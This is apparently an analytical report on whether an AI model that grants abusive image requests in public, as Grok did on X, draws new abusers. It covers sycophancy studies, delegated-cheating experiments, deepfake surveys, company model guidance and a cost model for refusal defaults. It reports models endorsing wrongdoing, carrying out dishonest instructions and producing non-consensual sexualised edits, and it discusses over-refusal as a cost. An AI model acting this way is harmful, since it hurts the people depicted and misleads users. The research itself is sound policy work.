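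Smith (2024), in *Chatbots and warning messages*, reports that in 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning, the user made no further banned search after the first warning. Some of these users carried on looking for legal pornography and others left. Searches for sexual images of children fell significantly over the 18-month project. Smith's employer, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, ran the project with the Internet Watch Foundation and Pornhub's owner, Aylo, and researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated it.

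The 82% is less impressive than it sounds because it has no comparison figure. A banned search returns no videos, so many people would have stopped after one attempt even if the page had been blank. The long-term fall could also have other causes, since no similar site without the chatbot served as a control.

But the partners switched the chatbot off for 28 days in the summer of 2023, and searches rose again. This is better evidence that the chatbot had an effect, although that month could have been unusual for other reasons. It also suggests that the effect depended on people continuing to see the message. If the chatbot had permanently changed what regular users thought acceptable, searches should have risen more slowly, unless most of the people searching were new.

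Very few users sought help. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.8 million displays of the chatbot and 1,656 requests for more information, or about one request for every 1,700 displays. The number of displays is uncertain, since Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues' slides on the evaluation, *reThink Chatbot*, give both the Internet Watch Foundation's count of 2.77 million chatbot sessions and Aylo's count of 2.2 million sessions with a warning. People can stop without asking for help, so the low response doesn't mean the project failed, but it does mean that its main achievement was the fall in searches on one site. Nobody tracked whether the same people searched on other sites.

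A small group carried on despite repeated warnings. In the interview study *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen an online warning, and the rest said they ignored it or closed the page. But the study recruited people who had offended, so it was unlikely to include anyone a warning had stopped.

Another randomised trial gives a reason for caution about how men respond to warnings. *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* tested messages about sexual predation on a live communication platform. The messages reduced rule-breaking and risky behaviour among high-risk women for up to 12 weeks, but had no effect on men. The authors suggest that women took the messages more seriously because they are more often the victims. Men do respond to some warnings, since the visitors to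 Prichard's decoy sites were probably almost all men. Those warnings appeared just as the men were about to act and were about what might happen to the men themselves.

### Approval from an assistant

There is much less research on what happens to people after an assistant grants a harmful request, partly because it would be unethical to give participants abusive pictures and watch what they do next. Researchers have instead studied the effects of an assistant's approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how people react when an assistant takes their side in a quarrel.

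The researchers first measured how often AI models endorse bad behaviour. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plainly harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

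Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a conflict from Reddit and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. Everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

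| Experiment | Belief in being right, approving versus disapproving reply | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from an AI or a person | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Among those who had received a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though participants didn't have to send it. The effects were about the same whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and whether participants believed it came from an AI or a human, although they trusted a human adviser more.

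None of the participants received a neutral reply, so part of the difference may have come from disapproval making people more contrite than they would have been on their own. This matters less for an assistant that has to either grant a request or object to it, because the relevant comparison is between those two responses. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because participants often read them as approval. If users react to pictures in the same way, an assistant that produces an abusive image without comment may seem to approve of it. Nobody has tested this, and the situations differ because someone who asks for a picture isn't asking whether it is right to make one.

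The experiments measured what people thought of their own conduct, not what they thought others do or accept. Approval from an adviser who seems objective resembles an injunctive norm, and the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as more objective. But approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so users may have felt better about themselves because nothing reminded them of whom they had hurt. An excuse like this can work even on someone who knows that everyone else would disapprove.

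Participants were also about 13% more likely to say they would use an approving model again for similar questions. A permissive assistant could therefore increase the number of requests without increasing the number of people who make them. A company that judges its model by how often users return would have a reason to keep it permissive.

### Advice to cheat, and cheating by proxy

Advice can go further and encourage a person to do something wrong. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) had people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn more by lying. Some people first read advice that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Advice to be dishonest increased lying whether an AI or a human had written it, and telling people which had written it made no difference. Advice to be honest didn't make people more honest.

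This asymmetry fits the idea that advice works mainly as an excuse. People who already want the money can use encouragement to lie as a reason to take it, but they learn nothing new from a reminder to be honest. The asymmetry also suggests that a refusal with a lecture may do little to improve the requester's morals, even though the refusal itself prevents the picture from being made. The participants had seen no evidence of how many other people lie, so the result doesn't test a descriptive norm, although someone might take the advice as a sign that lying is acceptable.

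Besides advising, an assistant carries out the act, which may make wrongdoing easier to live with. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a similar die-rolling task but let people hand the reporting over to a machine. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give the machine explicit rules for what to report, about three quarters were. When they only had to set a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, between 12% and 16% were honest.

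People who give a machine a goal can benefit from a lie without telling it or spelling it out. This distances them from the act, and it doesn't require them to change their beliefs about other people. The result held whether participants chose to delegate or had to, so dishonest people's preference for using the machine can't fully explain it.

In further experiments, people gave instructions in ordinary language to either a human or an AI model. They didn't consistently ask the AI to cheat more than they asked the human. The main difference was that the AI models were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human assistant's refusal can be an obstacle to wrongdoing, and a compliant model removes it. Specific prohibitions made the models comply less often, but usually didn't stop them altogether.

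Distance from the act probably matters less for abusive pictures than the lowest honesty figures suggest. A user who asks for a named woman in a bikini has spelled out the act, much like the people who had to write explicit rules, most of whom stayed honest. The user also has a victim in mind, while a false die roll only costs the researchers money. But the user doesn't have to edit the photograph by hand, and some people who would find that repellent may be willing to type a sentence. Being spared the editing is as attractive in a private chat as in a public thread, so it could create new abusers even if no onlooker saw the result.

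## Surveys of what people think others do and accept

The norm-signal hypothesis requires onlookers to change their beliefs about other people, so their initial beliefs matter. Americans greatly overestimate how many people post harmful comments, but researchers have rarely asked how common or accepted people think synthetic intimate imagery is.

### Overestimating the number of abusers

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 1,090 Americans in three studies between June 2023 and April 2024. Participants guessed what share of active Reddit accounts had posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months, a figure taken from an earlier analysis. A comment qualified if software predicted that nine people in ten would find it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. The 295 participants in the first study guessed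 38% on average, while the earlier analysis had found about 3%.

The same people guessed that these accounts wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, toxic or not, close to the true figure of 33%. They estimated how much the toxic accounts post fairly well but greatly overestimated how many people were posting. Readers of public requests to an assistant could easily make the same mistake. Repeat requesters made more than half of the confirmed requests in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, but someone who sees those requests one at a time can't tell that.

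The size of the error depends on the definition of toxicity. If a comment counts as toxic when only half of people would object to it, 33% of accounts qualify, and the average guess across the three studies (about 41%) is much closer. To check that participants understood the strict definition, Lee and colleagues had 185 people sort 20 Reddit comments into toxic and non-toxic. They sorted accurately but still guessed that 45% of accounts were toxic. The sorting may have been easy, though, if most of the non-toxic comments were plainly harmless, so people could still have had milder insults in mind when they guessed.

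People also tend to overestimate the size of any small group, so a guess of 38% may partly reflect how they handle percentages. Time spent on Reddit was not clearly related to how accurate the guesses were. If seeing abuse inflated the guesses, heavy users should have guessed higher, though hours on Reddit are a crude measure of how much abuse someone sees.

In the third study, 611 people read one of two texts, chosen at random. One gave the true figures and said that most people never share toxic content, and the other described how Reddit began. People who read the true figures felt better and saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens, but they were no less cynical and no more trusting.

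Participants also underestimated how much other Americans shared their wish for less harmful content, and reading the correction reduced this error. Information about what people do (a descriptive norm) changed beliefs about what people like to see, which is close to an injunctive norm. If this also works in the other direction, a run of abusive requests could make readers think that the public doesn't mind such pictures. Lee and colleagues didn't test that or measure whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. The experiments on litter and comment threads measured behaviour, but most didn't ask people what they believed.

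### What people think of sexual deepfakes

In May and June 2023, *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, including Australia, Mexico, Poland, South Korea and the United States. Only 28% knew even a little about deepfake pornography, so the questionnaire explained that AI can put other people's faces on pornographic actors. Respondents then rated whether various acts should be a crime, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely).

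Respondents were most lenient about viewing deepfake pornography. They rated sharing a fake of an ordinary person 0.68 points more harshly than viewing one. Whether the victim was a celebrity made almost no difference. Men were more lenient than women about every act, by 0.58 points for viewing fakes of celebrities and 0.37 for paying someone to make a fake of an ordinary person. On a separate scale from 1 to 7, people in all ten countries strongly rejected the idea that victims shouldn't get upset, with average agreement between 1.4 and 1.8.

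Respondents also judged paying someone to make a fake more harshly than making it oneself, by 0.33 points. Umbach and colleagues suggest that people see the extra effort as a sign of malice. If so, people may judge a one-line request to an assistant less harshly because it takes almost no effort.

*Violation of my body* (2024) found a similar pattern among 315 Americans who considered hypothetical deepfakes of themselves. They strongly opposed anyone making such material without their consent and were even more opposed to sharing it, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some found seeking it out more acceptable than making or sharing it. This matters in a public thread, where everyone who scrolls past sees the material. A reader who takes other onlookers' silence as approval may be partly right about viewing but is probably wrong about making and sharing.

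These answers may overstate how strongly people object to what Grok mostly produced. Umbach and colleagues asked about pornographic videos, and the respondents in *Violation of my body* imagined themselves as the victim. Someone could be horrified by both and still have little objection to a photograph of a stranger edited to show them in a bikini.

The most widely quoted figure comes from an April 2025 survey for British police. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25% of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales either found it legally and morally acceptable to view, share, create or sell a sexual deepfake of someone who hadn't consented, or felt neutral about it. People who found these acts acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to hold misogynistic views and to feel positive about AI.

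The 25% includes people who felt neutral, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the public approves. In the same survey, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful. If everyone was asked both questions, at least 17% of respondents called them harmful but didn't object to them. Most also considered other crimes, such as the theft of a phone, more harmful.

The survey's sample matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, but Crest Advisory, the firm that ran the survey, told Ofcom that its design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population. The National Police Chiefs' Council nevertheless opened its press release, *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), with the finding that one in four people see nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes or feel neutral about it. That finding might reassure a man who had assumed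 that everyone would condemn him, so the 92% figure would have been a safer one to lead with.

Young people gave similar answers. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). When asked whether deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown, 84% said yes, 7% said it depends and 9% said no. The most common reason for saying no was that the pictures aren't real.

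Beliefs about the law were less firm. In Thorn's survey, 19% thought it was legal for someone under 18 to make a deepfake nude of another minor. In a survey in England and Wales, only 14% of respondents knew about the current legislation on deepfakes. People who don't know the law may infer what the authorities permit from what they see a large company's product do, though neither survey tested this.

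### How many people admit to it

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries, 2023 | Had made, posted or threatened to post a pornographic deepfake video | 1.8% |
| Umbach and colleagues | The same | Had been the victim of one of these acts | 2.2% |
| Crest Advisory | 1,700 people aged 16 and over, England and Wales, 2025 | Had made a deepfake of any kind | 5% |
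| Crest Advisory | The same | Had never made a deepfake, but would, and wanted to make a sexual one of someone they know | 3% |
| Thorn | 1,200 Americans aged 13–20, 2024 | Had made a deepfake nude of someone else | 2% |
| Thorn | The same | Knew someone who, as a minor, had made one of another minor | 7% |

The 3% in England and Wales is the closest these surveys come to measuring latent demand. It represents 51 respondents who, eight months before the surge on X, hadn't acted on the wish. Some may have meant a picture that a partner would agree to, since the published wording doesn't mention consent, and others may have answered without much thought. Still, with a share this large, a permissive assistant could have led many people to become abusers without giving anyone a new desire. The figure can't show whether the respondents were waiting for an easier tool or for a sign that others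 wouldn't mind.

Thorn's 24 self-confessed makers described motives such as curiosity, revenge and sexual pleasure, and some mentioned pressure from friends, including one who did it for a dare. About 71% had discovered the tools through social media. That is consistent with people learning from others' posts that abuse is possible, but the figure doesn't show whether those posts made abuse seem acceptable.

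About 8% of respondents to Crest Advisory's survey (243 people) had already seen a sexual deepfake of a stranger before Grok made such material so visible. Of those, 56% had seen one on social media.

Self-reports probably undercount abuse. Some perpetrators won't confess even anonymously, and others may decline to take part. Umbach and colleagues counted only videos that respondents identified as deepfakes, which leaves out still pictures, the main product of the surge on X. Victims often don't know that a picture exists. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) gives this as one reason even its high rates may be underestimates. Almost a quarter of its respondents, who came from several countries, reported experiencing some kind of image-based abuse. Altered images were the least common kind.

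But false confessions can inflate these small figures. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" carelessly or as a joke, that would account for more than half of the 1.8%. Umbach and colleagues removed people who rushed through the questionnaire, which should have helped. Even so, men in their survey were about twice as likely as women to report that someone had made a deepfake video of them (1.6% against 0.7%), although the vast majority of such videos online show women. The researchers suggest that blackmail of men, which may leave nothing online, could explain this, but careless answers could also explain it.

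A change in norms could also distort the answers. If sexual deepfakes came to seem normal, more people would admit to making them, and the reported rate would rise even if the real one didn't. A new law could make fewer people admit it. Parliament passed a law in June 2025 making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes without consent, so people in England and Wales now have more reason to deny doing so than they had that April.

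Asking about friends avoids some of this reluctance, but the answers are harder to interpret because several people may know the same offender. If 2% of young people make deepfake nudes and each respondent knows the secrets of just three or four others, 7% would know a maker. The 7% therefore doesn't show that the true rate is above 2%.

### The questions that are missing

The hypothesis is about what people believe about others, but in most of these surveys respondents answered questions about themselves. Thorn's 2023 survey of 1,040 Americans aged 9 to 17, described in *1 in 10 minors say peers have used AI to generate nudes* (2024), came closest to measuring the descriptive norm. In it, 11% believed that friends or classmates had used AI to make nudes of other children, and another 10% preferred not to say. The question measured whether children think any of their peers do this, but not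 how many. None of the surveys had respondents estimate how many other people approve of sexual deepfakes.

Such questions wouldn't be hard to add. Thorn has asked minors whether it is normal for people their age to share nudes of themselves, and 31% of teenagers said yes, while 17% said they had done so. A survey could ask the same about fake nudes of classmates, but "normal" can mean either common or acceptable, so it would be better to ask about each separately.

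All of these surveys predate January 2026, so they can't be used to compare responses before and after the surge on X. Comparing different surveys is also unreliable. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a British survey of about 1,400 people, found that 8% had created a deepfake, while Crest Advisory found 5% a year later. The share is unlikely to have fallen as the tools became cheaper and easier to use, so the gap probably comes from differences in wording or sampling. Thorn's figures of 11% in 2023 and 7% in 2024 don't show a trend either, because the questions and ages differ. Thorn surveys minors every year, so its survey would be useful for detecting a change if the wording stayed the same.

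Suppose a repeated survey found that people thought sexual deepfakes had become more common, but still expected others to condemn them as strongly as before. The belief that they were more common would reduce the stigma, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model, and this could lead to new abusers. But people could also give the same answers if they had become alarmed and readier to report abuse. News coverage could also have led people who had never seen an abusive thread to think deepfakes were more common.

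If people instead came to think that others were more tolerant of such pictures, but not that more people made them, the number of requests would probably not be the cause. The company's compliance or its owner's jokes would be more plausible causes. The change would matter most to people who want these pictures but are ashamed to be seen asking for them, though some may already make them in private.

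Either change could happen while respondents' own approval stayed the same, as happened after the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. Umbach and colleagues' questions could therefore get the same answers before and after January 2026 even if the hypothesis were true.

A before-and-after survey would still have to separate the effect of Grok's compliance from the effect of the reaction to it, since governments and newspapers condemned the pictures within days. It would help to compare people who had seen the pictures on X with similar people who had only read the news. The survey would also have to be large. With 1,700 people in each round, sampling error alone could move a figure of 25% by about three percentage points. A rise in admitted abuse from 1.8% to 2.5% could easily be chance, but if it were real, it would mean 350,000 more abusers in a country with 50 million adults.

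## Choosing defaults for assistants that answer in public

A company whose assistant replies in public has to set defaults now, although nobody has measured how many onlookers start making abusive requests because they saw one succeed. Some defaults don't depend on that measurement. An assistant should refuse to sexualise a photograph of a real person without their consent, in public or in private, because the picture harms the person in it.

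Defaults are harder to choose for borderline requests, because the same words could come from an abuser or from somebody harmless. A user might ask for a swimwear edit of a photo that may or may not show the user, or for a cruel joke about a named person. The right default depends on who tends to send such requests, and perhaps on how the assistant's public answers change who sends them.

### How two companies tell their models to think about who is asking

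Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, to train them. Claude usually can't check who a user is, so Anthropic suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same message. If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should answer. It should be more hesitant to give step-by-step instructions for making such gases. Because so many people send similar messages, Anthropic calls Claude's decisions "more like policies than individual choices".

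The share of harmful users that would justify refusing a task depends on the stakes. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. It can do others even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because the harm is small or everyone else benefits a lot.

This exercise works well for private conversations, but it treats the group of 1,000 people as fixed. Claude looks for the best reply to them as if that reply had no effect on who asks next, but a public reply might. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 mean harm, all 50 get what they want in front of an audience, and ten onlookers copy them. The next group then has 60 people who mean harm, and the policy that suited the first group may not suit this one.

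Anthropic's constitution for Claude considers this kind of feedback when it discusses honesty. It warns that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and that a dishonest answer that seems justified at the time could damage trust in Claude later. The norm-signal hypothesis applies similar reasoning to harmful requests. The constitution's general guidance on harm could support giving this effect more weight or less. It says Claude should give more weight to harms that affect many people, but less to harms that happen through somebody else's free choice, and an onlooker who copies a request has made such a choice.

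An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2025, relied more on what the user had revealed. OpenAI (2025) told the model to refuse anyone who states a criminal purpose, even if it would give the same information to somebody else, because helping would be "an implicit endorsement". For example, the model should give the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius to a user who asks for it, unless the user wants to know how much explosive to buy. If the purpose is unclear, the model should assume good intentions. It should never ask users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse.

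An endorsement is close to an injunctive signal, but OpenAI applied this rule to private conversations as much as to public ones. One of its examples does assume that the model's policy can change people's requests. A father of two asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. The model should offer general arguments rather than ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored propaganda by posing as the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI expected people to change how they ask once they know the policy, but did not suggest that the policy would change how many people want propaganda.

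Under the October 2026 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI wants its models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Those consequences could include onlookers copying a request, if there is evidence that they do.

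The new edition also makes following relevant social norms a default, which could cause problems in an abusive thread. A model that judged what is normal from the 20 requests above it would make the same mistake as a reader who assumes those 20 people are typical.

### When recruitment changes the better default

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether the group of people who make harmful requests is fixed. Suppose a public assistant receives 1,000 requests to edit a photograph so that the person in it is wearing swimwear, and it can't tell whether that person has agreed. Of these requests, 950 are harmless because users are editing pictures of themselves or of willing friends, and the other 50 are harmful.

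The company assigns one penalty point for refusing a harmless request and 15 for granting a harmful one. Refusing everything therefore adds up to 950 points, and granting everything adds up to 750 if nobody copies what they see.

Suppose each granted harmful request leads to R new harmful requests, which the assistant also grants. As in the branching model, this multiplies the harm by 1/(1 − R). Nobody has estimated R for requests to an assistant, so the low and high values below, 0.16 and 0.4, come from the range of estimates for hateful posts and toxic comments.

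The company could also grant the request but show the result only to the person who asked. If this prevents all recruitment and inconveniences each harmless user by a tenth of a point, the total is 845.

| New harmful requests per harmful request granted (R) | Grant in public | Grant, but show only the requester | Refuse | Cheapest default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 750 | 845 | 950 | Grant in public |
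| Low (0.16) | 893 | 845 | 950 | Show only the requester |
| High (0.4) | 1,250 | 845 | 950 | Show only the requester |

If the only options are granting in public and refusing, refusing becomes the better default when R rises above 1 − 750/950, or about 0.21. At that value, about five granted harmful requests bring in one more. Showing the result only to the requester becomes better than granting in public at a lower value, 0.11.

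More generally, if h is the harmful share of requests, D the cost of granting a harmful one and w the cost of a wrongful refusal, refusing becomes better than granting in public when

R > 1 − hD / ((1 − h)w).

The harmful share of requests usually matters more than R does. With the costs above, granting requests in public is better than refusing if less than 3.8% are harmful, even at the high value of R, and refusing is better if more than 6.25% are harmful, even with no recruitment. Recruitment changes the choice only when the harmful share is between those two figures, so a company that knows neither the harmful share nor R should probably measure the harmful share first.

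The calculation also assumes that only granting harmful requests draws in new abusers, but onlookers often can't tell which requests are harmful. Copyleaks traced the bikini trend on X to performers who had asked Grok for pictures of themselves, and a stranger could easily have concluded from those replies that Grok would undress anyone. If granting any request, including the 950 harmless ones, can draw in an abuser, refusing becomes better at a much lower threshold of one new harmful request for every 76 requests granted.

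Seeing harmless requests succeed also attracts harmless users, and if a company refuses, those people miss out on the benefits. If public answers raised harmless and harmful requests by the same proportion, recruitment wouldn't affect the choice of default.

Since R covers copying for any reason, a company can choose a default without knowing whether norms are responsible.

### Six choices

| Choice | What the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
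|---|---|---|---|
| Where the output appears | Show edited images of real people only to the requester | Moderate | Outsiders can't see or count abuse |
| Public and private rules | Stricter in public for borderline requests, the same for clear abuse | Weak to moderate | Some lawful public expression |
| How a refusal appears | Hide the request too, or else refuse briefly in view | Weak | Users can use refusals to find the limits |
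| New features | Launch with limits and loosen them later | Moderate | Harmless users have to wait |
| Charging for access | Don't rely on it as a safeguard | Weak | People who can't pay lose access |
| Misuse figures | Publish them, counting people as well as outputs | Weak on wording | Some readers may still take them as encouragement |

The case for showing images only to the requester rests mainly on experiments in which people who saw less abuse also wrote less of it. The most relevant contrary result is from Facebook, where hiding single borderline comments had no clear effect on other people in the thread. Private delivery helps even if nobody copies what they see, because the victim's friends won't find the picture under her own photograph unless the requester posts it there.

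Private delivery also removes embarrassment, which may deter some people from making harmful requests. In Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin's experiment, more people gave to an anti-immigration organisation when they expected nobody to find out. In the worked example, private delivery becomes worse than refusing if it increases harmful requests by more than 14%. Private delivery would also have prevented outsiders from counting Grok's images in January 2026, so a company that chooses it should keep its own count and let independent researchers check the figures. Ordinary text answers give much less reason for privacy. A correction of a false rumour, for example, is useful largely because other people can read it.

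A company may also want stricter rules in public than in private, and existing policies allow for this. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lets rules vary by product. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be more careful in consumer products than when developers use it directly, because consumers are more likely to be vulnerable. Both provisions could cover public threads, where the extra care would be for the audience as well as the user.

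However, the model first needs a signal that its replies are public. OpenAI pointed out that a model running inside another company's product can't detect how its messages relate to what the end user sees. That company therefore has to specify who can read the model's replies.

It should also reconsider who can override each default. In the October 2025 edition, the model avoided abusing individuals unless a user explicitly told it to. That is reasonable when a balding professor asks for jokes about himself. In a public thread, the same rule could let one user remove another person's protection, and that person may be reading. OpenAI also had a category of rules that only the company could change, and a public assistant's rule against abusing third parties would fit better there.

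Stricter public rules can mislead people about what a company objects to if its private rules are too loose. X's January limits on Grok didn't cover its separate app or website, so someone who noticed could reasonably conclude that the company objected to the publicity, not the pictures. This is a reason to treat clear abuse the same way everywhere.

When the assistant refuses, the company has to decide what onlookers see. If the assistant says nothing, the request stays in view with no sign that anyone objects. Hiding both the request and the reply avoids this, and the German forum experiment gives some support for doing so. If the request has to stay up, the experiments with swept litter and prohibition signs slightly favour a short, plain refusal. A private message to the requester can add that the requested picture may be illegal, since legal warnings deterred some people from entering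 Prichard and colleagues' fake pornography sites.

The two companies wrote their advice on wording with the requester in mind. Anthropic suggests that when a request is almost always innocent, Claude can decline without judgment and acknowledge that this user probably means no harm. This is considerate in private, but in public, people who do mean harm can read the same reassurance, which may make the refusal seem less disapproving. A neutral sentence about the rule, such as "I don't edit photos of people this way", avoids accusing the user or reassuring everyone else.

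A refusal should at least be recognisable as one. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude needn't give its reasons but should be open about not helping. The missing replies and generic error messages that Reuters got from Grok don't meet that standard. Replacing clear refusals with error messages would do little to stop users from working out which wording gets through, because they can learn nearly as much from an error message by trying again.

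Launching a new feature with limits has better support than most of these choices, because starting too strict is easier to correct than starting too loose. A strict company can loosen its rules next month, while a company that tightens them later may face users who resent losing something they had and abusers who have learned enough to continue with other tools. If beliefs about what others do have also changed, they may take years to recover, just as tax evasion took years to fall back after the poll tax. The evidence for this comes from theory, one tax and the events on X, so it is suggestive at best, but a short delay does little harm.

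A gradual launch could also produce the missing evidence. The company could let everyone use an image feature but hide the assistant's image replies from a randomly chosen half of users, then count how many people in each half make a first abusive request. This would expose nobody to more abuse than an ordinary launch. It would need a large platform, because if one user in 10,000 would make such a request anyway, detecting a 20% increase takes more than four million people in each half.

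Charging for access clearly reduces volume, but when X restricted image generation to subscribers, the share of Grok's images that showed people in minimal clothing also became much smaller. Losing free users at random would not have changed that share. Subscribers may want different things, or they may be more careful because their payment details identify them. Grok may also have become stricter that week, or the craze may have passed.

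None of these explanations makes a subscription a good safeguard. Onlookers can still see what subscribers get, and a company that sells access to a feature people use for abuse may seem to approve of the abuse. The most committed abusers are also likely to pay. Harmless users who can't afford a subscription lose the feature, which conflicts with the aim OpenAI stated in March 2026 of making AI freely available.

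The Petrified Forest signs are a reason to word misuse figures carefully, but not a strong enough reason to keep the figures secret, because victims, regulators and researchers need to know how much abuse there is. If a company reported only that its assistant granted 1,526 abusive requests in the sample behind *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, readers might picture a large number of abusers. Counting people as well would show that about 96% of those who asked for an image made no confirmed abusive request. The company could also report how many accounts it suspended, so that the figures don't suggest that abusers go unpunished.

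### The case against strict public defaults

A strict default on borderline requests mostly refuses people who have done nothing wrong. In the worked example, 95% of refusals are mistakes. Askell and Carlsmith write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and list failures such as citing unlikely harms, assuming bad intent and giving a weaker answer without admitting it. They suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy, paternalistic ones. This scenario is close to real for a public assistant, since reporters of both kinds can read every reply.

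When a question could lead to harm, an assistant can often give a limited answer instead of complying fully or refusing. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training a model to give as much help as it safely can, whereas older training taught it either to comply or to refuse. Someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display might be planning a celebration or building explosives, and a general answer can help with the celebration without giving a bomb-maker the details they need. OpenAI reports that this approach improved both safety and helpfulness. It works less well for pictures, because a request to undress somebody often has no safe part to fulfil. For borderline pictures, an assistant can avoid most wrongful refusals by showing the result only to the requester.

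Strict defaults can also suppress lawful expression. OpenAI committed in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* to letting people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". A mocking picture of a president is lawful in many countries, and it has little point if only its maker can see it. Private delivery partly answers this objection, because users can still post the picture themselves, and onlookers then have less reason to think that the company approves.

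A crude filter would also block people who discuss abuse to oppose it. The October 2025 Model Spec let the model quote a line of extremist propaganda for a user who wanted to know why it was harmful. A public assistant needs the same exception, but it has to make the critical purpose obvious to readers who see only the reply. Satire is a weaker argument for allowing sexual fakes of famous people, because respondents surveyed by Umbach and colleagues judged these fakes almost as harshly as fakes of ordinary people.

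Displacement is a more serious problem for strict defaults, because a refused user may go to a tool with no safeguards. Suppose that 40% of the harmful requesters in the worked example get an equally harmful picture elsewhere. The total for refusing is then 950 + 300 = 1,250 points, the same as for granting in public with high recruitment. If more than 40% succeed elsewhere, refusing is the worse choice. But if a picture that stays private does half as much harm as a public one, refusing is worse only if more than 80% succeed elsewhere.

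Nobody has measured this share for an assistant. The studies of closed forums suggest that it is high among committed abusers and lower among casual ones, who are also the people a public example is most likely to recruit. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to refusing as a way to stop established abusers than to refusing as a way to keep abuse out of public view.

Reactance seems less serious. Users may treat a public refusal as a challenge and compete to get past it, and an audience could make that more fun. But in Deshmukh and colleagues' data, most people whose story requests were refused didn't simply send them again. The branching model also suggests that refusals can reduce harmful outputs on the platform even if they provoke some new requests, and limits set at launch should provoke fewer.

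One can also object in principle to refusing borderline requests because of their effect on norms. Such a refusal denies a harmless user something in order to influence what strangers think, and few people would want a chatbot to decide how society's standards should develop. OpenAI shares this worry, warning in its 2026 Model Spec (quoted by Mowshowitz) that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency.

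The objection is strongest when the model makes such judgments itself, case by case and without telling anyone, and weaker when a company publishes a rule in advance, applies it to everyone and justifies it by the harm to the people in the pictures. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance in its new rules. A company with a public assistant could do the same, and in particular ask the people whose photographs its users want to edit.
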